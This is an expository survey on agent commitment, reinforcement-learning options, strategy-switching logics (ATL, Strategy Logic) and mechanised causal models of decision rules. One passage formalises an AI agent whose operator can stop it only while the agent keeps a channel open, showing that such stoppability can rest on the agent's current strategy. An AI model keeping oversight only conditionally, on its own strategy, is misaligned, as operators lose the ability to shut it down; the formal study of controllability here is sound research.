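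Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. In quickly changing worlds, cautious agents could do better, at least when planning took little time, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. Bold agents also improved if they replanned when their target hole disappeared, the sort of event an override is meant to catch.

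A larger experiment by Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, complicates this picture. She used an extended Tileworld in which agents could also stockpile tiles and had to maintain their fuel supply, so they had more to deliberate about. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the agent needs to move one square. Her least committed agent always stopped to consider changes it perceived, while her most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it.

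The most committed agent scored higher at every rate of change. The table gives the $t$ statistic (the lead divided by its standard error) at six of the rates. With this many trials, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ statistic | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The lead also grew at first and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack attributes the growth to the agent having more options to consider and less time to consider them. In a fast world, though, the agent can complete only a few of its possible tasks, so it matters more if the filter makes it miss a good one. At the highest rate, both agents scored so badly that their scores could differ only a little. At the lowest rate, scores varied widely between trials because an agent could sometimes complete every task.

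Pollack describes her results as a replication and extension of Kinny and Georgeff's, and both experiments support commitment. But caution never outperformed boldness in hers. One likely reason is that a faster world increases both sides of the inequality $pG > c$, because a plan is more likely to be outdated and the agent loses more with each tick it spends thinking. Which effect is larger depends on how long deliberation takes. Her most committed agent also followed a filtering strategy that allows for overrides, so it was not bold in quite the same sense as Kinny and Georgeff's. The general advice to be bold in slow worlds and cautious in fast ones is therefore less well supported than it sounds.

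### Options and the interruption theorem

Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at a similar middle layer by a different route. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an *option* as a triple

$$o = (I, \pi, \beta),$$

where $I$ is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, $\pi$ is the sub-policy it then follows, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. For example, a robot could have an option for leaving a room. It can start the option anywhere in the room, it then steps towards the door, and it stops once it is through. A single action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

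The agent chooses among options much as it would choose among actions, except that an option can last for several steps. If option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps and ends in state $s_k$, its value under the best later choices is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_k, o')\right].$$

Here $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ are the rewards along the way, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance outcomes, including how long the option lasts. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a charger and no other reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that takes three steps to get there is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

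Two robots in the same place in the same world can move in different directions because one is leaving the room and the other is heading for the charger. Each robot's current option, the sub-policy it is following, thus plays the same role as the internal state of a finite-state machine.

In the basic scheme, a robot sticks with an option until the stopping condition applies. Sutton, Precup and Satinder Singh proved that it can do at least as well by being less loyal. Take any policy for choosing among options. Let $V(s)$ be the value of choosing afresh in state $s$, and $Q(s,o)$ the value of carrying on with the current option, both under that policy. Now change the policy in one respect, so that the agent drops its current option whenever

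$$Q(s,o) < V(s).$$

The new policy is worth at least as much as the old one from every state, and strictly more from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching such an interruption.

The idea of the proof is that an interruption replaces a lower value with a higher one. This raises the value of every earlier state that can lead to the interruption and lowers the value of none. The same argument then applies to any later interruptions. Suppose the robot has six steps left to the charger, so carrying on is worth $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$, when a door opens onto a three-step route worth 8.1. The robot should turn at once, even if its current option would never have stopped there.

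The theorem is compatible with Bratman's view that an agent should often refuse even to consider a better route. It assumes that the agent already has both values and can compare them at every step without losing any value by checking. Under that assumption, each check in the example with a 10% chance of an outdated plan would gain 0.5 on average and could never hurt. If each check instead used up 1 unit of value, the agent would lose 0.5 on average. The theorem also assumes that the values are correct. An agent that relies on rough estimates may drop a good option because of an error in one of them, and then drop the next for the same reason.

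A penalty for switching brings the two kinds of advice closer together. *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb et al., 2018) adds one to a method for agents to learn their own options. An agent should then switch only if the improvement exceeds the penalty. Without a penalty or something like it, learned options tend to shrink until each lasts a single step, and the middle layer no longer does anything.

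Free interruption can also make the layer impossible to detect from behaviour. If an agent always runs whichever option is best in the current state, then apart from ties the state alone determines its next move. Knowing which option the agent is running doesn't improve a prediction already based on the state. A plan can be detected in behaviour only if the agent sometimes sticks to it when it would have chosen differently by deciding afresh.

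Engineers usually design options by hand or build a system to learn them, but something similar can develop in a network that has only learned to predict sequences. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) started with models trained to predict what comes next in records of behaviour from grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. They then trained a second network to steer each model by changing its internal activity. This second network learned a set of controllers, each of which produced a meaningful stretch of behaviour and had a learned condition for stopping. Reinforcement learning that chose among these controllers succeeded on tasks with rare rewards where ordinary fine-tuning, which works one action at a time, failed.

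A controller and its stopping condition correspond closely to $\pi$ and $\beta$. The result is weaker evidence that the original model was already following its own plans, because Kobayashi and colleagues built the second network to look for long stretches of behaviour and used tasks that naturally divide into them. Detecting plans that a network uses without such help is a separate problem.

### Agents that switch among strategies

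A simpler kind of middle layer is a timetable. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, studied *composite* agents, which have a list of strategies and follow one at a time. The agent moves to the next strategy on the list when the active one offers no legal move or its time budget runs out. Each strategy's budget starts at five steps and doubles whenever the agent returns to that strategy within the same day. The agent passes its observations to all its strategies, so the inactive ones can keep their memories up to date.

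Each simulated day, the agent has to find its way from the centre of a 15-by-15 grid to food in one corner. It sees only the adjacent squares. In the main test barriers fill 30% of the grid, about a tenth of them change place overnight, and 2% of moves go astray. Madani and colleagues averaged the number of steps over 20 days in each of 50 environments:

| Agent | Mean steps to food |
|---|---|
| Random moves, without needless backtracking | 536 |
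| Follow the smell of food, then random moves | 200 |
| Follow the smell of food, then go to the least-visited square | 99 |
| Plan from a remembered map, then go to the least-visited square | 80 |
| Complete knowledge of the grid | 15.5 |

The map-using agent came closest to the minimum even though it had no sense of smell. It needed the second strategy because on the first day it did not know where the food was and so had nothing to plan towards. Its advantage depended on knowing roughly where it was. As more moves went wrong, its map became less reliable, and eventually the agent that followed the smell did better.

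How long to stick with a strategy mattered a great deal for the agent that alternated between smell and random moves. With a fixed budget of five steps, it never finished, because it returned to following the smell too soon and walked back into the same dead end. It averaged 127 steps with a fixed budget of 20, 229 with a fixed budget of 80, and 200 with doubling budgets. For the map-using agent, doubling did slightly better than any fixed budget in the test. Doubling is thus a reasonable choice for an agent that can't tell in advance how much persistence a task requires, though it can take many more steps than a well-chosen fixed limit.

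Madani and colleagues count steps and ignore the computation needed to plan. Their results therefore bear on when to abandon a failing strategy, not on Bratman's question of whether reconsidering is worth the time. The map-using agent replans freely when it meets an unexpected barrier. It typically planned once a day when there were no overnight changes or stray moves, and five or six times a day when there were both.

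Whether a composite agent has changed strategy depends on what "strategy" means, as with Adaptive Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma tournament. Taking a new route around a barrier changes only the agent's plan, while using up a budget changes its active strategy. Its list and budget rule stay the same in both cases.

### Whether the upper layer is an agent

We can describe the part that chooses among strategies as a manager and the strategies as its staff. This is literally true of some systems. A company, for example, chooses what its departments do, and both consist of people with aims. In a published conversation with Claude, Anthropic's language model, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that such cases call for a theory of *hierarchical agency*, meaning agents that contain other agents. He borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this test, it makes sense to treat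 a system as an agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict what it does. A system has hierarchical agency if both the whole and its parts pass the test.

Kulveit wants a formalism that uses the same type of mathematical object at every level. It should allow a company and its employees to hold different beliefs, and allow one level to have goals about another, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people had plenty of practical knowledge about conflict and cooperation but no common mathematics for them. One intended use is for AI systems whose training has produced partly separate tendencies, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. He wants to express what it means for the whole system to treat these parts fairly as its values develop.

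Options meet his first requirement only weakly. A policy over options and the sub-policy inside an option are both policies, but in the standard model they serve the same reward, and an option has no beliefs that could differ from those of the level above. There is even less reason to call the timetable in a composite agent an agent. Anyone who knows the list and the budgets can predict every switch, and attributing a desire for food to the timetable would not improve the predictions.

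One commenter on Kulveit's post doubts that the idea fits even the human mind. The commenter thinks that a mind has many components, but few of them are much like agents, and that describing them as agents isn't very useful. The commenter also thinks the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists, and expects the first generally intelligent AI systems to resemble minds in this respect. This is compatible with Kulveit's test, which is whether the description helps with prediction. But it means Kulveit needs cases where treating the parts of a mind or a model as agents predicts something that treating them as mere components would miss, and the discussion gives none for AI systems.

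Another commenter proposes a more precise test, while calling it extremely simplistic. A decision counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each decide by tossing a coin. Each player passes the test, because tossing could be her single best choice if she believes that the other's move depends on how she decides and that a definite choice would let the other outguess her. The pair, treated as one agent, fails because it has no opponent who could outguess it. The two tosses give an average over four definite outcomes, at least one of which must be as good as the average, so tossing can't be the single best choice. If both players make definite choices instead, the pair passes too.

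## Logics for naming, combining and switching strategies

A robot with several options, or an agent that works through a list of strategies, follows some rule for moving from one to the next. Proving general facts about such rules requires a language with names for strategies and ways of combining them. The logician Johan van Benthem (*In Praise of Strategies*, 2007) complains that game theory hardly has such a language. Much of the field is about whether equilibria exist. Most logics for games can likewise express that a player has a strategy for some purpose, but they have no terms for the strategy itself.

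### From existence claims to programs

Suppose player A moves once and then player E moves once. The formula

$$[\text{move-A}]\langle\text{move-E}\rangle\varphi$$

means that after every move by A, E has some move that makes $\varphi$ true. So E has a strategy for bringing about $\varphi$, but no part of the formula stands for that strategy.

A longer game needs a longer formula of this kind, and an endless game needs a recursive definition. Player $i$ can keep $\varphi$ true for ever from a position if $\varphi$ is true there and $i$ can ensure that the next position is also one from which $i$ can keep $\varphi$ true for ever. At least one move must lead to such a position if it is $i$'s turn, and every move must if it is the opponent's.

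When there are finitely many positions, this definition also gives an algorithm. The algorithm starts with the set of all positions where $\varphi$ is true. It removes any position where it is $i$'s turn and no move stays in the set, and any position where it is the opponent's turn and some move leaves the set. It repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove. Player $i$ can keep $\varphi$ true from exactly the positions that remain, by always moving to another of them. The algorithm therefore finds a strategy, but the formula does not name it.

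Van Benthem names strategies with *propositional dynamic logic*, whose terms are programs built from tests and actions, such as "if the door is shut, open it; otherwise go through". A program can stand for a strategy, so one can write that this particular strategy forces play through positions where $\varphi$ is true. Every strategy in a finite game has such a program, provided the language can describe each position, because one can list the moves. Van Benthem admits this result is trivial. A program may also leave several moves open, which he thinks makes good sense for plans.

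In *Axioms for composite strategies*, Ramanujam and Simon build strategies from instructions of the form "if $\psi$ is true, play $a$", where $\psi$ can refer to the past. If $\psi$ is false, the instruction permits any move. Their connective for responding to an opponent, $\pi \Rightarrow \sigma$, means "follow $\sigma$ if all the opponent's moves so far have conformed to $\pi$".

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one could use this connective to write "cooperate if the opponent has always cooperated". Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all meet this specification, so a player who switches from tit-for-tat to grim trigger after a defection has followed the specification throughout. Adding "defect if the opponent has ever defected" leaves only grim trigger.

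Ramanujam and Simon also give rules for proving that a strategy $\sigma$ keeps a condition $\beta$ true. Such a proof uses a condition $\alpha$ that is true now, implies $\beta$, and stays true after every move that $\sigma$ permits and every move by the opponent. The proof must also show that $\sigma$ never leaves the player without a move. Their axiom system is complete, meaning that every formula that is true in all models has a proof.

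### Keeping an option open

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which has become the standard logic of strategic ability. Its formula $\langle\langle a \rangle\rangle \varphi$ means that agent $a$ has a strategy that ensures $\varphi$ whatever the other agents do. The symbol $a$ can also stand for a group of agents who each follow a strategy. The operator $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next moment" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "now and at every later moment".

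Consider a software agent that looks after a file. At each moment it can wait or delete the file, and deletion is permanent. Let $p$ mean that the file is gone. Then

$$\langle\langle a \rangle\rangle \mathbf{G}\,(\neg p \wedge \langle\langle a \rangle\rangle \mathbf{X}\, p)$$

means that the agent can keep the file for ever while always being able to delete it next.

In ATL this is true as long as the file exists. Always waiting makes the outer claim true, and deleting at once makes the inner claim true at every moment along the way. No agent can follow both strategies, but ATL doesn't require it to, because at each $\langle\langle a \rangle\rangle$ the agent chooses a new strategy and drops any that an earlier part of the formula gave it. Logicians call such strategies *revocable*.

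Thomas Ågotnes and colleagues studied *irrevocable* strategies in 2007. Here the agent keeps its first strategy when the inner claim is evaluated, and the formula is false in every model. The outer claim is true only if the first strategy excludes every course of play in which $p$ ever becomes true. The agent's further choices can only exclude more courses of play. So $p$ is false at the next step in all the remaining ones, and the agent cannot ensure $\mathbf{X}\,p$.

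The right reading depends on the question. An engineer deciding whether to let the agent delete files should use the revocable reading, because the agent's present strategy may not last. The irrevocable reading is better for modelling promises. In one of van Benthem's examples, player A can end the game, which gives A 1 and E 0, or let E choose between 100 for herself with nothing for A, and 99 each. E would take the 100, so A ends the game. If E can promise not to take it, A will let her choose and both get 99. Van Benthem models the promise by deleting the move from the game. If E could revoke the promise when her turn came, she would take the 100, so A would still end the game.

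### Holding other agents to their strategies

Suppose an AI agent has a stop button that works only while the agent keeps a channel open. In each round the agent opens or closes the channel, and at the same time its operator $o$ decides whether to press the button. Let $s$ mean that the agent has stopped, which is permanent. The formula

$$\langle\langle a \rangle\rangle \mathbf{G}\, \langle\langle o \rangle\rangle \mathbf{X}\, s$$

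seems to mean that the agent can behave in such a way that the operator can always stop it. One would expect this to be true, since the agent can always keep the channel open. But in ATL it is false while the agent is running. When one evaluates the operator's ability, the agent is no longer committed to anything, so the operator would have to be able to stop it even if it closed the channel.

*Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2013) compares several ways of dealing with this. In *ATL with strategy contexts*, a context stores the strategies that earlier parts of the formula introduced. The agent therefore keeps the channel open while we evaluate what the operator can do, and the formula is true. But this assurance is weaker than knowing that the operator can stop the agent whatever the agent does, because it relies on the agent's present strategy and may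 no longer hold after somebody retrains the agent.

*Strategy Logic* splits $\langle\langle a \rangle\rangle$ into a quantifier $\langle\langle x \rangle\rangle$, which means "there is a strategy $x$", and a binder $(a,x)$, which means "agent $a$ follows $x$". The binder replaces any strategy the agent already has and leaves the other agents' strategies unchanged.

This is just what one needs to express a Nash equilibrium. Let $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ be the goals of players 1 and 2. An equilibrium exists if

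$$\begin{aligned}\langle\langle x_1 \rangle\rangle \langle\langle x_2 \rangle\rangle (1,x_1)(2,x_2)\big[&(\langle\langle y \rangle\rangle (1,y)\psi_1 \rightarrow \psi_1)\\ \wedge\ &(\langle\langle y \rangle\rangle (2,y)\psi_2 \rightarrow \psi_2)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first line inside the brackets means that if player 1 could reach her goal by changing to some strategy $y$ while player 2 keeps $x_2$, she already reaches it with $x_1$. The second line is the same for player 2. To deviate, a player must be able to drop her own strategy while the other player keeps his. Plain ATL does not hold the other player's strategy fixed, and irrevocable strategies would prevent her from dropping her own.

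If there are more than two possible payoffs, one can include a clause for each payoff level. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation fails the clause for "at least 5", because player 1 could get 5 by defecting but gets only 3. Mutual defection satisfies every clause, since a player who deviates gets 0 instead of 1.

### Refining a strategy instead of replacing it

Strategy Logic cannot directly express that an agent adds to its present strategy, as a woman on her way to buy a book does when she chooses a shop. Chareton and colleagues designed *Updatable Strategy Logic* to express this. Its binder, $(a \rhd x)$, adds a strategy to those the agent already has, and its *unbinder*, $(a \not\rhd x)$, removes one. The sequence $(a \not\rhd x_1)(a \rhd x_2)$ replaces $x_1$ with $x_2$.

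An agent can follow two strategies at once only if at least one of them allows more than one next state. Chareton and colleagues therefore treat a choice as a set of possible next states. Two strategies are coherent if their choices always share at least one next state. If two choices conflict, the earlier strategy takes priority, so binding the agent to a new strategy doesn't by itself cancel an earlier commitment.

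The difference matters for claims that an agent can always do something. A sailor with a single flare can always light up the sky at the next step if she never fires it, but she loses that ability once she does. Another agent controls a lamp and can either switch it on or leave it to other people, in which case it may be on or off. If her strategy is always to leave it to others, she can still add the choice to switch it on next, because "on" is among the states her strategy allows. Her original strategy remains in force afterwards, so she can do the same again.

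In Strategy Logic the formula

$$\langle\langle x_1 \rangle\rangle (a,x_1)\,\mathbf{G}\,\langle\langle x_2 \rangle\rangle (a,x_2)\,\mathbf{X}\,p,$$

with $p$ for "there is light", is true of both people, since each can drop the first strategy. With the additive binder it is true only of the person with the lamp. Chareton and colleagues call hers a *sustainable* capability and the sailor's a one-shot capability.

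They also consider an agent who can sustainably choose between $p$ and not-$p$. She needs a strategy that leaves both open, so that she can add either choice whenever she likes. They prove that Strategy Logic cannot express this kind of control, even in models where choices can lead to several possible next states.

In Updatable Strategy Logic, different formulas can describe an agent that fills a gap in its plan and one that gives up its plan, even if both make the same moves. The formulas differ in whether the old strategy continues to restrict what the agent may do later.

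### Making the strategy part of the state

Most of these logics use strategies to generate courses of play without recording in them which strategies the agents used. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, instead make each agent's strategy a component of the state of the whole system. They write $\sigma(j)$ for the component that holds agent $j$'s strategy, and can then express that agent $i$ knows which strategy $j$ is using:

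$$\exists x\,\big(e_{\sigma(j)}(x) \wedge K_i\, e_{\sigma(j)}(x)\big).$$

Here $e_{\sigma(j)}(x)$ means that $j$'s strategy is the same now as in state $x$, and $K_i$ means "$i$ knows that". So there is a state $x$ for which $i$ knows that $j$'s current strategy is the one $j$ has in $x$. Knowing $j$'s strategy is different from knowing what $j$ will do next, which $i$ might know without knowing how $j$ would respond to anything else.

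With the same notation one could write that $j$'s strategy is about to change:

$$\exists x\,\big(e_{\sigma(j)}(x) \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\neg e_{\sigma(j)}(x)\big).$$

A model can represent an agent changing its strategy during play only if the modeller allows the component that holds the strategy to vary. The agent can then change its strategy without changing its behaviour, as when a programmer edits a tit-for-tat machine while the opponent is cooperating. The modeller must also decide what to put in the component, because it stays constant if it holds one long strategy but changes if it holds only the part that the agent is currently following.

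### The cost of checking

A computer can check whether a formula is true in a given finite model, a task called *model checking*. The method of removing positions quickly checks a claim that one player can keep a condition true. Richer logics can need much more time or memory. The original procedure for full Strategy Logic can take longer than any fixed tower of exponentials ($2^n$, $2^{2^n}$ and so on). For a fragment that can express Nash equilibrium, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, though it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The richest of Huang and van der Meyden's logics can require exponential memory, but they identify useful fragments for which polynomial memory is enough.

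The cost also depends on what the agents can see and remember. Logicians distinguish four types of strategy:

| | Agent remembers the whole history | Agent uses only what it observes now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the full state | IR | Ir |
| Agent sees part of the state | iR | ir |

An agent that cannot tell two situations apart must act the same way in both, so it may have no strategy for a goal that a better-informed agent could reach.

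Zhang, Song and Chen (2018) point out in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* that the usual semantics applies these types only to the group whose ability is in question, and lets all other agents use strategies that depend on the full state and the whole history. Suppose several self-driving cars each see only part of the road and have limited memory, and one asks whether some of them can avoid a collision whatever the others do. A positive answer is conclusive, but after a negative one, the group may have failed only because the other cars used information they would not really have.

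Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing each agent's type in the model. As long as no agent has type iR, checking an ATL formula in their model requires at most polynomial memory. Checking a formula of ATL*, a version of ATL that allows more ways to combine statements about time, can take doubly exponential time.

The problem becomes undecidable when agents have partial sight and full memory, which means no program can give the right answer in every case. This holds even for the simple claim that two such agents can together keep a condition true forever. A program that could always check this claim could also solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

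### Partial strategies and the splice

Updatable Strategy Logic can express that an agent adds or drops a strategy, but it has no name for a strategy made by following one for a while and then switching to another. In *Stability under Strategy Switching* (2009), Paul, Ramanujam and Simon introduce a language with such names. Like Bratman, they consider agents with limited resources. Their players start with a few partial strategies, watch what happens and switch.

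In their model, a partial strategy specifies an action at some histories and permits any available action at the rest, so it amounts to a set of full strategies. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a rule that fixes the move at three of the five histories leaves two open, which gives a set of $2^2 = 4$ full strategies.

Their basic operation is a splice. The player follows one strategy $\mu_1$ for $k$ rounds and another, $\mu_2$, from then on. If $|h|$ is the number of rounds in history $h$, then

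$$(\mu_1^k\mu_2)(h) = \begin{cases} \mu_1(h) & \text{if } |h| < k,\\ \mu_2(h) & \text{if } |h| \geq k.\end{cases}$$

The second strategy applies to the whole history, including the rounds before the switch. Suppose an opponent defects only in round 2, and the player changes from tit-for-tat to grim trigger after round 3. Grim trigger prescribes defection in round 4 because the history contains a defection. If the player had started grim trigger with a blank record, she would have cooperated in round 4 and every later round. The phrase "tit-for-tat, then grim trigger" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which earlier rounds the second strategy takes into account.

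Paul and colleagues note that the splice is itself a strategy, since it assigns an action to every history. Splicing thus turns the redescription of a switch as one longer strategy into an explicit operation.

### Five ways to combine strategies

Paul and colleagues then define a small language for describing how a player might switch. Its starting points are partial strategies, which they call atomic, and it has five operators:

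| Specification | What the player does |
|---|---|
| $\pi_1 \cup \pi_2$ | Follows $\pi_1$ or follows $\pi_2$ |
| $\pi_1 \cap \pi_2$ | Follows both, which must not conflict |
| $\pi_1 \frown \pi_2$ | Follows $\pi_1$, then switches to $\pi_2$ at a time not fixed in advance |
| $\pi_1 + \pi_2$ | Follows either one at each point, going back and forth freely |
| $\psi?\pi$ | Follows $\pi$ whenever $\psi$ is true of the history, and otherwise does anything |

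Suppose the atomic strategies are "always cooperate" and "always defect". Over the first three rounds, their union allows only CCC and DDD. A switch from cooperation to defection allows CCC, CCD, CDD and DDD. Free alternation allows all eight possible sequences.

Their main example comes from cricket. A bowler delivers the ball to a batsman, and can bowl it short, at a good length, to the off side or at the batsman's legs. The specification

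$$\sigma_{\text{short}} \frown \sigma_{\text{good}} \frown \sigma_{\text{legs}}$$

describes a bowler who starts with short balls, changes at some point to good-length balls and later starts bowling at the legs. It doesn't give a reason for either change.

The test operator can supply one. Suppose the bowler keeps bowling short until the batsman hits a short ball for six, the highest-scoring hit, and then changes to a good length. Let $q$ mean "a short ball has gone for six at some time so far". One can then write

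$$(\neg q)?\sigma_{\text{short}} \cap q?\sigma_{\text{good}}.$$

Paul and colleagues use union here instead of intersection, but this doesn't quite fit their definitions. A test lets the bowler bowl any ball whenever its condition is false, so the union would also include a bowler who bowls short until the six and then bowls whatever he likes.

Paul and colleagues call a specification *switch-free* if it contains neither $\frown$ nor $+$. This bowler's specification is switch-free, even though he changes what he does after the six. One can write grim trigger in the same way, with two tests, so it is switch-free too. In their language, a change with a stated trigger can count as part of a single strategy, while an unexplained change needs a switching operator.

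### Whether play settles down

Paul and colleagues ask what eventually happens if all players follow such specifications. They assume that the game has finitely many positions and that each atomic strategy needs only bounded memory, which lets them translate every specification into a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the strategies that fit it. The machine may allow several next states because a specification usually leaves some choices open.

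To model a switch from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, one can run the machines for both in parallel and add a marker for the one whose output the player is using. The marker can change only once, from 1 to 2, but if the player can alternate freely, it can change in both directions. Two-state machines for tit-for-tat and grim trigger, together with the marker, give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combined states. Play can reach only six of them, because grim trigger is always in its defecting state when tit-for-tat is. Since both machines run from the start, the second machine's state already reflects the history of play when the player switches to it.

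The next step is to combine the machines for all the players with the game into a single graph. Each node consists of a position in the game and a state for each machine, and the graph includes only the moves that the machines permit. Paul and colleagues prove that a program can always determine whether play eventually settles into a given region. The program checks whether the corresponding part of the graph is a maximal connected component and whether every path from the start leads there.

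Two grim triggers, for example, cooperate from the first round onward. Osborne and Rubinstein's two erratic machines instead repeat a five-round pattern that includes all four combinations of moves, so their play never settles into a smaller set of combinations, even though neither machine changes.

A second theorem concerns whether a particular player eventually stops switching if play settles into a region. The program tracks which parts of her specification are still relevant, since a player who has used $\frown$ to move from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ cannot go back. For each relevant part without a switching operator, it then checks whether play would stay in the region if she followed only that part.

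The proof is only a sketch, but this test seems closer to checking whether the player still needs to switch than whether she will. If two strategies both keep play in the region, a player with the specification $\pi_1 + \pi_2$ could alternate between them forever. Ruling this out would require a further assumption, such as that she stops switching when she has nothing to gain from it.

The question is decidable, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of players and the length of their specifications. Paul and colleagues say they want to show that such algorithms are possible, not to study how fast they can be. The method also has a more basic restriction, since it needs the whole game as a finite graph. They acknowledge that this may be inappropriate in many contexts, where a set of rules would be a more natural description.

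### Costly switches and disappearing options

Switching also carries no penalty in this model, unlike reconsideration in Bratman's account of plans. Paul and colleagues suggest studying strategies with different costs. Economists have studied repeated games in which changing actions lowers a player's payoff. According to *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (2021), such costs can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they can also make punishment too costly.

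The usual payoffs illustrate both effects. Suppose both players have cooperated so far and each change of action costs 2.5. A player would gain 2 by defecting in the last round, so the cost deters her. But if she starts one round earlier and keeps defecting, the other player would gain only 1 by retaliating in the last round, so the cost deters him too. She then gets 5 twice instead of 3 twice, so she gains 4, which exceeds the cost of 2.5.

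A cost for changing actions differs from a cost for changing strategies. If changing actions has a cost, a tit-for-tat player incurs it every time she responds to a change in her opponent's behaviour, even though her strategy stays the same. She incurs no cost if she switches to grim trigger while both players are cooperating.

Behaviour can also change because options disappear. In *Dynamic Restriction of Choices*, Paul, Ramanujam and Simon describe a toll road with electronic lanes and one staffed booth, where some drivers pay cash to avoid being tracked. As more people use the electronic lanes, the booth becomes too expensive to run and closes. A driver who always paid cash now has to do something else, even if she would go back to the booth once it reopened. In the formal model, if a player picks an action that is no longer available, the history records a null action, which counts as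 forced rather than as a strategic choice.

In the switching paper, where the options stay fixed, the number of switches depends on how the modeller writes the strategy. "Cooperate for three rounds, then defect for ever" needs only a four-state machine, so the modeller may include it as an atomic strategy, and a player who follows it never switches. The same strategy also fits the specification "always cooperate $\frown$ always defect", under which the player switches after round 3, although her moves are the same at every history.

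Some AI agents' software includes a written specification of their strategy. If a program chooses among several sub-policies, engineers can log each change of sub-policy and count it as a switch. A single neural network that produces the same actions has no explicit sub-policies, so anyone counting its switches must first justify a way to divide its strategy.

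## Causal models that give decision rules their own variables

A neural network has no written specification of its strategy, but an experimenter can change the network's surroundings and check whether the way it picks its actions changes too. Describing such an experiment requires a causal model in which the strategy can have causes. In an ordinary causal diagram, each variable stands for something that happens, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent's action has a variable, but its strategy does not, because the strategy is the way the action depends on other variables. Mechanised causal models add a variable for the strategy.

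### Two layers of variables

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) starts with an ordinary causal diagram of a game. The diagram's *object-level* variables are the events, decisions and payoffs of a single play. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

They then add a *mechanism variable* for every object-level variable, representing how its value is determined. For a coin toss, this is the coin's bias. For a decision, it is the agent's *decision rule*, which gives the probability of each option for each set of information the agent might have at that point. An agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules. A tilde marks a mechanism variable, so $\tilde D$ is the decision rule for the decision $D$.

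Mechanism variables can also have arrows between them. If an agent would use a different decision rule if it learned that a coin had a different bias, an arrow runs from the bias to the decision rule. Causal modellers often exclude such arrows because they assume that one mechanism can change without affecting the others. Decision rules violate this assumption because agents take the rest of the game into account when choosing them. Two players' decision rules can also depend on each other, which creates a loop in the diagram.

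Finally, each decision rule needs a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules the agent might choose for each setting $\tilde c$ of the other mechanism variables. An agent that plays a best response, for example, chooses from

$$r_D(\tilde c) = \arg\max_{\tilde d}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid \tilde d, \tilde c\big],$$

where $U$ is its payoff. Hammond and colleagues use a relation instead of a function because several rules may be equally good. If every agent has one decision and plays a best response, the combinations of rules that satisfy all the relations are the Nash equilibria. A modeller can also describe agents that settle for nearly the best payoff, or that act at random, so "rationality" here just means some specified way of choosing rules.

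An arrow into a decision rule is superfluous if changing the mechanism at its tail, with the others held fixed, never changes the list of rules the agent might choose. Hammond and colleagues prove that, for best responses, one can identify the superfluous arrows from the shape of the object-level diagram, without knowing probabilities or payoffs.

### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The mouse gets 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise ($U$).

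The object-level diagram is the chain $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule $\tilde D$, the slip parameter $p$ (as $\tilde X$) and the cheese parameter $q$ (as $\tilde U$).

A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

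Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. If $q$ falls to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left instead.

| $p$ | $q$ | Success going right | Success going left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

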